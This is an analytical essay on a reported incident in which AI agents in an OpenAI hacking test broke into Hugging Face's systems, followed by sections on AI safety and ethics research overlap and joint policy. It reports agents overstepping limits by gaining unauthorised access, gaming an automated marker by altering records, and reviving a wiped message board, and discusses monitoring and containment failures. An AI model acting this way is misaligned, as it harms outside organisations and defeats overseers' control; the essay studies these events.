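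Some agents thought private data at Hugging Face might show how the marking worked. On 11 July, around 700 of them helped break into the company's systems. The agents coordinating the attack all stopped early the next day, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

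The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that it misled them. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing such terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. Although the investigators were independent of OpenAI, they were not neutral about the risk, since Cotra had been worried about AI long before the investigation.

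### How good a demonstration it was

The attack was realistic in that it hit a real company, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally limit what GPT-5.6 Sol will do in hacking tasks. The investigators think these filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Whether anyone steered the agents is harder to judge. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions ruled it out. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built to misbehave. But the exercise was about hacking, and a commenter on Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had trained this model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. Such training makes an agent more likely to look for help in places it shouldn't when it is given an impossible task.

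Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. Weaker evidence suggests that the behaviour was not a fluke. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* traces the agents' first message board to May. OpenAI wiped the server that held their messages on 6 July without understanding how they were using it, and two days later new agents were communicating through it again. Fowler (2026) notes in *Fragments* that, after the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. However, the companies reported these cases themselves, and nobody outside them has reproduced the behaviour.

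People concerned about AI risk had long predicted in general terms that AI would pursue goals past the limits its makers set, but they had not published a falsifiable forecast of anything like this attack. Cotra's own essay about it is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### What each reading explains

Many people concerned about AI risk saw the attack on Hugging Face as a small version of what they had warned about. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of the 533 already active on the message board joined in. Thorstad had argued that language models, unlike simpler systems, understand moral objections, but these agents stated the objection and went ahead anyway. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it judged that 66 had a broad interest in obtaining shared infrastructure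 or login details. That fits instrumental convergence, although nobody checked the classifications closely.

The facts fit less well with the idea of machines that seek power for themselves. The agents were trying to get a test score. Whenever the investigators saw an agent write about altering its records, the aim was to fool the automated marker, not people. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, which would be odd behavior for a system intent on self-preservation. Under Thorstad's distinction, the attack supports the claim that AI agents will sometimes seize access that helps them with a task, but it provides little evidence that they would go on to disempower humanity.

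Other people think the agents simply did as they were told. In answers to readers that Formosa Deportiva reposted, a reporter says the swarm was told to pass a test and was doing so. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* calls the behaviour obedience, not rebellion. This explains why nearly everything the agents did led back to the test, but not why they broke its explicit rules.

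Denying that the agents "rebelled" is also not much of an objection to step 2 of the argument for existential risk, which says that a system may pursue what training rewarded instead of what people want. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, compare AI agents to genies that grant a wish in a way nobody intended, and give the example of an agent that got someone into a full gym class by finding out how to cancel other people's reservations. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, published in War on the Rocks, warns against treating the swarm as human but calls the technical explanation more troubling in some ways, because it means agents can deceive without malice. People who disagree about whether the agents "rebelled" may therefore agree about everything that happened.

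Many software engineers blame poor containment. Fowler compares the attack to a virus escaping from a laboratory and says the companies' controls are insufficient. There is good evidence for this. In June an agent had gained administrator access to the system that agents later used for their messages, and OpenAI approved new tests one day after wiping that system. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the monitoring was not running.

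Bad containment explains how the agents got out, but not why so many tried. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented this attack, but that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that will require investment.

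The computer scientist Cal Newport suspects that companies run these tests for the publicity they get from topping hacking leaderboards. He describes an agent as a simple program that prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out, and repeats. He argues that the original goal gets garbled after thousands of rounds. He adds that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that models trained on science fiction tend to imitate it.

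Newport is right that dramatic quotations from agents prove little, but here the agents' written reasoning explains their actions. Agents that already had the right answers kept working for days, which would be pointless unless they expected someone to check how they got those answers. One of Newport's commenters also objects that the agents pursued a few technical goals intelligently and persistently, so their behavior doesn't resemble a garbled message.

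The idea that the story mainly serves the industry explains OpenAI's control over the inquiry better than how the story became public. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI before it knew who was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). The newsletter Big Technology adds that talk of danger invites pauses that would cost AI companies revenue.

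### Did skeptics change their minds?

No published survey seems to have asked the same skeptics about extinction both before and after July 2026. The latest AI Impacts survey came too early, and the Cybernews poll asked a different question. The remaining evidence is a handful of public statements, which probably overrepresent people with firm opinions, because a researcher who privately doubled her estimate of the risk has no reason to announce it.

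Some of these statements show people changing their views on security but not on extinction. In *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), a columnist and former software developer writes that the machines "violated assumptions I once considered basic", above all the assumption that a program stays inside its testing environment. The columnist is still not persuaded by many of the doom scenarios.

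Narayanan and Kapoor's essays come closest to a record of views before and after the incidents. In April 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control would need neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their September 2026 essay on the incidents describes how new evidence has changed their views on AI safety. They now call for research into controlling more capable agents, tools that put existing methods into practice, and standards that make companies use those tools. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. Some of this continues their earlier thinking, since their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from March 2024 arguing that safety is not a property of the model itself.

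Newport first described the swarm as a standard technique in which one program hands out pieces of a task to others. Commenters pointed out that the agents had been working separately and had found each other, and he added a correction on 1 September. He still thinks these systems "will not be the future of AI". But he wants companies to stop such experiments and regulators to impose strict liability, so he could be a useful ally to a safety group even if it never changed his views on extinction.

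The Social Europe article describes a test its author had proposed before learning of the attack, under which a system has real agency if it can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. A minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical. The author still concludes that the incident confirms his view that such systems have no agency. He could argue that the refusals came from training and not from the agents' own values, but a test that allows this answer after the fact can hardly produce evidence against his view.

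Others rejected the extinction argument after the attack, but there is no clear earlier statement of their views to compare. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but argues that there is still reason for concern because software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

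A skeptic can reasonably change her mind about security after a break-in and hardly at all about extinction. A break-in shows that agents can get past computer defences, but not whether an AI could make and spread a lethal virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that such an attempt would probably fail if a single piece were out of place. A skeptic may also have updated by the right amount without anyone noticing, because if she started with a very low estimate and treats the attack as weak evidence, she will sound just as skeptical as before.

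The attack should also give concerned people reasons to worry both more and less. Cotra calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. But the agents wrote down their plans where people could read them, and monitoring would have caught them early. Someone who had assumed that dangerous agents would hide their intentions from the start has reason to worry slightly less, at least about this generation of models.

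### Using such evidence fairly

People can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing what a result would mean before they see it. They can start with the definition of loss of control. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) defines it as models departing from authorised limits until a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the outcome. Stuart Russell says significant loss-of-control events are already happening. A skeptic could answer that OpenAI's staff were able to stop the agents but weren't watching. The definition doesn't settle whether such a case counts as loss of control, so two people who plan to use it should decide in advance.

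They could also agree on tests that would distinguish between the competing interpretations. Each test could run on a simulated network with no connection to a real company.

| Repeat the test with | Result that supports blaming the set-up | Result that supports the concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Only solvable tasks | Agents stay within their limits | Many agents still look for ways around them |
| A model with no training in persistence or collaboration | Agents give up or report that the task is impossible | Agents organise anyway |
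| An explicit ban on entering other organisations' systems | Agents obey | Agents discuss the ban and break it |
| Monitoring switched on | Staff stop the agents in time | Agents learn to hide from the monitors |

Both sides should write down how much each result would change their estimates, and someone should publish the results whichever way they turn out. If only alarming results are published, readers cannot tell how much weight to give them. If a laboratory tries 50 scenarios, each with a 2% chance of producing a frightening result by accident, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one. A report that left out the other scenarios would make that result look like a discovery.

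Companies' incident reports have the same weakness. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* says that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them. Such reports would be much more informative if they also gave the number of similar tests in which nothing went wrong. In July, 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands joined the message board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, that is at most about 6%. Skeptics may cite that percentage, while people worried about AI risk may cite the 90% of active board members who joined the attack. The low percentage does not show that the other agents would have refused, because most of them may never have found the board.

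An inquiry should also try to find the cause. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. The answer matters to both sides, because a fault in one experimental model is a much smaller problem than a tendency that appears whenever companies train agents to be persistent.

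Someone who brings up the attack in conversation should start with a neutral description. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to metaphors such as "sandbox breakouts" and "rogue agency", and a listener worried about AI will object as quickly to "just a software bug". A fairer description is that AI agents broke into another company's computers, against their instructions, to find out how a test was marked. The speaker can then ask what the listener would have expected to happen.

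## Shared research problems for AI ethics and AI safety

A bridging problem is a research problem that both AI safety and AI ethics have reason to work on. For example, an AI ethicist may want OpenAI to answer for the attack on Hugging Face, while a safety researcher fears that the next attack will be worse. Both need to know why OpenAI's monitoring was not running, and they could investigate that together without agreeing about the risk of extinction. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish work on such problems from attempts to merge the two communities or reconcile their moral outlooks, which they think may be neither possible nor desirable.

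### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often people in the two fields work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics. A language model then discarded papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

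Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links they counted joined two people from the same field. The share would have been about half if authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, so the separation is real. But 51% of the authors had used keywords from both fields, and the published percentages are consistent only if everyone counted belongs to one field or the other. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have excluded these mixed authors from the calculation or assigned each to one field. The "mixed" label is also loose, because "testing" is one of the safety keywords. An ethicist who writes about testing software for bias could count as mixed without any contact with safety researchers.

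Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the chain from Ana to Chloe runs through Ben. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the chains. (The 5% is of papers in the abstract but of authors in the detailed results.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people connect much of this network, whichever fields their co-authors belong to, so the 88.1% figure is little evidence that they play a special role in linking safety and ethics.

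Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of same-field links from 83.1% to 85.8%, and removing 400 raised it to 90.7%. Prolific authors therefore seem to cross between the fields more often than others do, and losing them would leave the fields further apart. Removing the 100 authors also reduced the share of chains that ran through the top 1% of authors from 58% to zero, but this is weaker evidence. The same thing happened in the shuffled networks, presumably because the top 1% is only about 46 people and they were among those removed.

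Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. They connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so some of the distance between the fields may exist because ethicists work in small groups that are also far from each other.

These figures describe research fields, which are not the same as the two sides of the argument about extinction. The network leaves out preprints and blogs, where much of the work on existential risk first appears. Many of the safety authors in the network study problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and some may dismiss the fear of extinction.

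### Four ways of treating the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field, which co-authorship data do not show. They finished collecting their 3,555 papers in July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and the work of 35 laboratories and researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into four modes of engagement, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not get.

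| Mode | What it looks like | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Authors attack the other field's outlook, for example by arguing that talk of future threats hides the harm AI does now | 32 |
| Disengagement | Authors leave the other field's arguments alone, for example by treating the dispute as a distraction from technical work | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Authors include both fields' concerns but avoid the conflicts between them, as when one team handles fairness and another handles alignment | 72 |
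| Critical bridging | Authors say where the fields disagree and work on a problem that matters to both | 59 |

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions, and the integration score measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. Bridging papers scored high on both, confronting papers only on engagement, and coexisting papers only on integration.

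To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored the 172 papers it had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 disengaged ones. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures are not an independent check because they had seen the model's arguments by then.

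The count of 59 bridging papers could easily be too low, because the check covered only 100 of the roughly 3,400 disengaged papers. If one in a hundred of the disengaged papers belonged under bridging, the count would rise to about 93.

The 95.4% figure is also easy to misread. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but the model checked only whether a paper discussed the other field. An engineer who writes about faulty sensor readings and never mentions ethics would count as disengaged without having refused to engage. They give no comparable figure for other neighbouring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusual.

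The few papers that confront the other field or try to bridge the two give a rough idea of who is willing to cooperate. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 papers against 6), while safety papers were more likely to bridge (38 against 21). This fits Häggström's impression that the demands for silence come mostly from ethicists, though the numbers are small. Someone looking for partners could start with the 59 bridging papers, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their data.

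### From near-term and long-term to accumulating harm

Researchers were trying to reconcile the two fields well before the quarrels of 2023. Baum (2016) argued that nobody has to choose between the present and distant dangers of AI, because some measures address both. In a longer paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called the two camps presentists and futurists. He thought a more useful division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists who care about society could work together on changing the attitudes of AI researchers, designing safer systems and writing policy. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise argued, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), that it is a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected.

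Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves, because they run together four separate questions:

- Does the research concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Does it concern immediate effects or lasting ones?
- Are the effects well understood or speculative?
- Are they limited or extreme?

People can answer these questions in any combination. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses loans to one neighbourhood for twenty years. The technology is ordinary, but families who could not buy homes will have less to leave to their children long after the bank replaces the software. Research on this is near-term if judged by the technology and long-term if judged by the effects, so both camps could neglect it.

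The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 Etzioni replied to Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two actually disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the risk at that time. The labels have since become less accurate, because someone who expects superintelligence in five years regards extinction as a near-term problem.

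In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argued that the harms ethicists study could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligence suddenly destroys humanity or its prospects, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake media have made it nearly impossible to discuss public affairs sensibly, criminals break into networks through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack that uses AI then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and it also differs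 from gradual disempowerment because society itself breaks down.

Some invented figures show how accumulation would work. Suppose an attack of this size happens once a decade. If institutions are sound, society has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from each attack, and the risk over a century is about 1%. If years of disinformation and unemployment have raised that chance to 2%, the risk over a century is about 18%, because society is less able to withstand the same attacks. On this view, an ethicist who studies disinformation is also working on existential risk.

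The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and she gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed how far a shock can spread, but economies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that the complexity is realistic and calls for careful monitoring. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie, which makes the hypothesis hard to test for now.

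Ethicists have a different reason to be wary of joint projects, which might treat discrimination as important only because it could help bring down civilisation. A family that wrongly loses its welfare payments would then matter only as a warning sign. Kasirzadeh accepts that many social harms have no existential implications. A joint project should treat the family's loss as worth preventing whether or not it adds to a larger danger.

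### Whose values should a system follow?

The two fields overlap most directly in value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31% of bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning and 25% with teaching systems what people prefer, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers for each topic. Confronting papers dealt with both topics at least as often as bridging papers, so value alignment attracts researchers who want to fight as well as those who want to cooperate.

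Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to advise its staff on how to give bad news. Some families expect a doctor to tell the patient directly, and others expect the doctor to speak to the relatives first.

Safety researchers can contribute a training method in which people compare pairs of chatbot answers and a program called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Engineers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Safety researchers also study how this can go wrong, for example when a chatbot learns to flatter the people who rate it.

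Ethicists would ask whom the hospital consulted. If 70 of 100 raters prefer telling the patient and 30 prefer telling the family, the reward model will give "tell the patient" the higher score, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score will recommend this every time. If the 30 all come from one immigrant community, the chatbot will be wrong about that community's wishes in nearly every case. Ethicists have methods for involving such people in the design of a system, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods almost entirely absent from safety research.

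Some confronting papers question whether disputed values can be combined into a single target at all. An old voting paradox shows why this objection is serious. Suppose the chatbot can also recommend asking patients how much they want to know, and three groups of equal size rank the options like this:

| Group | Favourite | Middle | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tell the patient | Tell the family | Ask first |
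| B | Tell the family | Ask first | Tell the patient |
| C | Ask first | Tell the patient | Tell the family |

Two thirds of people prefer telling the patient over telling the family, two thirds prefer telling the family over asking first, and two thirds prefer asking first over telling the patient. Whichever option the chatbot recommends, a majority would prefer a different one. Asking more people would not help, because the problem is how their preferences combine. Somebody has to decide whose preferences to override, or let the advice differ between families.

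A joint study could train one chatbot on everyone's ratings pooled together and another that gives each community equal weight. These results are invented.

| Measurement | Pooled ratings | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority community accepts the advice | 92% | 78% |
| Minority community accepts the advice | 40% | 70% |
| Everyone together accepts the advice | 76% | 76% |
| Chatbot reveals private records when a user pressures it | 2% | 5% |

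A study that reported only the overall average would show no difference between the chatbots. An ethicist would insist on separate figures for each community, and a safety researcher on the test under pressure. Each would learn of a drawback that her own field's usual tests might have missed.

They could still disagree about which chatbot to release, because the figures do not determine how many leaked records are acceptable in exchange for serving the minority better. Other disagreements are more fundamental. The safety researcher may say that it will not matter whose values people choose if a much more capable system learns different goals in training (step 2 of the argument for existential risk). The ethicist may answer that a perfectly obedient system is dangerous if it obeys the wrong people. Another ethicist may say that the hospital should hire interpreters instead of building a chatbot.

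Cost and professional habit also stand in the way of such studies. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did, and they saw less advantage in research with human participants than researchers who study AI in its social setting did. Yet one technical researcher said of their own work that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", which is a question for the people the output affects. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study of how people interact with AI, which was estimated to cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Funders who want joint research should therefore expect to pay for human participants.

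### Technical robustness and other openings

Robustness means that a system keeps working when conditions change or when someone tries to fool it. About 20% of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 papers that bridge the fields would have dealt with it too, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found none among them or among the 32 confronting papers.

One likely reason is that a researcher can show that a filter stops more attacks without asking whose interests it serves, but can't avoid that question when choosing a chatbot's values. The scoring rules given to GPT-6 Luna probably contributed too, since showing how a lack of robustness leads to discrimination was not enough by itself to count as integration. Some of the disengaged papers may therefore be useful to both fields.

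Robustness raises questions for both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models biased against marginalised groups. Similarly, a new filter might block 95% of jailbreaks but also block 1% of harmless messages in standard English and 6% in a regional dialect. A safety team that counted only blocked jailbreaks would report a success and miss the discrimination that an ethics team would find by counting wrongly blocked messages. Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly. Problems like this may suit engineers who have no patience for arguments about extinction or justice, because they can work on the filter without settling those arguments.

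The largest opening for joint work may be the question of what tests of AI systems prove. It came up in about three quarters of the rare papers from each field, though this figure is rough because a language model identified the themes and no human independently checked them. Ethicists complain that many standard tests lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model believes a sentence may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". These are versions of the same complaint, and ethicists and safety researchers could together specify what a company must show before it calls a system fair or safe.

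By contrast, only six of the rare papers were about whether many individually safe AI systems could be dangerous together. That gap looks more serious than it did when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected the papers, because of the agents that organised the attack on Hugging Face.

### Objections to bridging

Ethicists who believe that talk of extinction distracts from present harms may fear that joint research will include them only for show. A laboratory could invite an ethicist to join a safety project, cite her work on discrimination and carry on as before. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may use the other field's concerns as "rhetorical cover", and Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for adding human participants to a study only to make it look valid. Kasirzadeh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Carnegie Mellon University, which may matter to skeptics who distrust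 the industry.

Safety researchers run a similar risk, because a small group that takes on present harms to win ethicists' support may become so busy with urgent complaints that nobody is left to study loss of control. Partners can protect themselves by agreeing in writing beforehand on who chooses the question, who controls the budget and whether each side may publish a dissent. An ethicist who can comment on the results but cannot change the question has probably been included only for appearances.

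Another objection is that fields learn more when they work separately. Two teams with different assumptions are less likely to make the same mistake, and a compromise between them might lose what was best in each. This is a much stronger argument against merging the fields than against a few more joint projects. Even if the number of bridging papers rose tenfold, to 590, they would be only about 17% of the sample.

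Bridging can also hide conflicts that people ought to have in the open. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation at its best can show whose evidence a field takes seriously and how money shapes its questions. They set aside cases where the fields' goals conflict, and admit that they may have undervalued confrontation as a result. One such conflict is over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models. Someone who fears that terrorists will misuse a model may want the company to keep it private, while someone who fears concentrated power may want the company to release it. Joint research could estimate both dangers, but the company would still have to choose whether to release the model.

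### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference for researchers from universities, companies, non-profits and governments. Unlike the two main ethics conferences, it attracts many technical safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller, whose study the association published in its proceedings in July 2026, praise it for bringing the fields together, but point out that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. If the sessions are divided the same way, a researcher could spend the whole conference among people from her own field.

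Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the association's 2026 conference. Technical, governance and social researchers rated the severity of four risks similarly, and participants overall rated human extinction and biased decisions as more serious than the other two. These results are encouraging, but people who attend a conference with both "safe" and "ethical" in its name probably take both subjects seriously already. Of the 93 survey respondents, 77 said they worked in more than one research area.

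Some interviewees were disappointed. One governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a researcher who studies AI in its social setting said that the attempt at bridging "didn't quite work this year". Two interviewees out of 17 are weak evidence about a whole conference, especially as the interviews were mainly about research with human participants. But the remark about money matches what critics of bridging would expect, and the organisers could check it by publishing how many speakers, reviewers and sponsors come from each field.

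Roytburg and Miller recommend sessions that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and review panels drawn from both fields. Mixed panels are a good idea because a paper then has to satisfy someone who does not share its assumptions. Compulsory co-authorship is riskier because a team could meet the requirement just by adding someone's name to the paper. The association could also hold sessions on what the fields still disagree about, with each side presenting the other's best objection. The researcher who was disappointed by the bridging also said that "we shouldn't expect fields to then just flatten their differences completely". The organisers could measure whether the conference creates new partnerships by counting the papers whose authors had never worked with anyone from the other field, and asking those authors a year later whether they are still working together.

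## Joint policy among people who disagree on reasons

Researchers who disagree about extinction can write a paper together and list their disagreements at the end. Legislators have to vote on a single text, but they can support it for different reasons. A senator who fears that AI will kill everyone can vote for the same bill as a senator who only wants to punish careless companies.

When people agree on a course of action but have different reasons for it, legal scholars call this an incompletely theorized agreement. Such an agreement lets people pass laws while they go on arguing about whether AI could cause extinction. It tends to break down when a later decision depends on the reasons.

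### From the courtroom to AI policy

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea to explain how judges with different philosophies manage to decide cases. He argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people who disagree about an abstract principle move to something more particular. Suppose three judges hear the case of an engineer whose company fired her for reporting a fault. One cares most about individual rights, another about good consequences and the third about tradition. All three can order the company to rehire her because the law protects people who report faults, without agreeing on the nature of justice.

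People can also agree on an abstract phrase. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives the example of freedom of speech, which people can write into a constitution without agreeing on what it covers. Agreements in open letters about AI are mostly of this kind, while a law giving companies 15 days to report an incident is an agreement on a particular practice. An abstract phrase can attract more signatures, but it postpones the hard choices.

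Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed such agreements between researchers who focus on AI's near-term effects and those who focus on its long-term effects. They think the method suits problems that require action soon, before people are likely to settle their deeper disagreement. They suggest four areas: the publication of research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that influence what people see and do. On disinformation, one person may want to protect the next election, while another fears that a society unable to agree on facts could not respond to a dangerous AI. Both can support a rule requiring companies to label synthetic video.

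Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they are united. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy as a result. A few selected cases are weak evidence for a general rule. The cost of an arms race also favoured the treaty, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after its leaders decided that missile defence was worth having.

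Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements fail. Because nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends, it may collapse without warning when a new question comes up. Two groups that settle quickly on one policy might both have preferred another if they had kept talking. The worst case is a vague text, such as a promise to develop AI responsibly, because it hides the disagreement without producing any policy. They therefore recommend keeping agreements close to specific actions.

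### Four policies and three sets of reasons

Suppose a legislator asks three advisers about four policies. One fears that AI could cause human extinction, one is an AI ethicist, and one shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology.

| Policy | Adviser who fears extinction | AI ethicist | Normal-technology skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report incidents | Yes. Small losses of control may give warning of a large one. | Yes, if the law also covers people whom software wrongly refuses a loan or a benefit. | Yes. Governments need to know which failures really happen. |
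| Outside auditors inspect companies | Yes. They should look for dangerous abilities and hidden goals, including during training. | Only alongside firm legal duties, and only if the companies don't choose the auditors. | Yes, but they should examine how customers use a system as well as the model itself. |
| The law protects whistleblowers | Yes. Employees may be the first to see that a system is out of control. | Yes, including the contract workers who label data and filter content. | Yes. It is cheap and useful however AI develops. |
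| Companies halt frontier training | Yes, if the halt covers all the leading companies. | Perhaps, but a halt would leave today's harmful systems in use. | No. It would be a drastic response to a speculative danger, and somebody would need great power to enforce it. |

All three support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Their support for audits is weaker than it looks. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls audits "a fairly weak foundation" in the institute's *Big Tech Moves Fast. DC Doesn’t*, because they leave underfunded outsiders to police some of the richest companies in the world. The ethicist could therefore support an audit law and then attack it as soon as a company used a clean audit to defend itself. The three do not agree on halting training.

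Even with the incident reporting law, some decisions would depend on the advisers' reasons. Suppose companies file 2,000 reports in the first year and the regulator can investigate only 100. In 1,960 reports, software treated someone wrongly, and in the other 40, an AI agent exceeded its limits without hurting anyone. The ethicist could easily spend all 100 investigations on the people who were harmed, while the adviser who fears extinction would start with the 40 agent reports. If the regulator chose at random, it would investigate about two of those 40.

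The advisers would do better to bargain over what counts as a "serious incident" while they still need each other's support. Leaving the term undefined would avoid the argument, but an official would then decide for them. They might reserve 30 investigations for agents and 70 for harm to individuals, and agree to review the split after two years.

### Common ground between rival forecasters

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* tried something similar in a joint essay. The essay began at a workshop CSET hosted in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from his conversations with both teams, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views.

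Kapoor and colleagues list 11 points of agreement. Several depend on "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| What both teams accept | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. | When it will arrive. The three authors of *AI 2027* gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect it soon. |
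| AI may soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail to book a flight reliably in 2029. | How much high scores reveal about real work. |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI if alignment failed. |
| Today's AI should not control critical systems. | Whether people should hand over important decisions later. |
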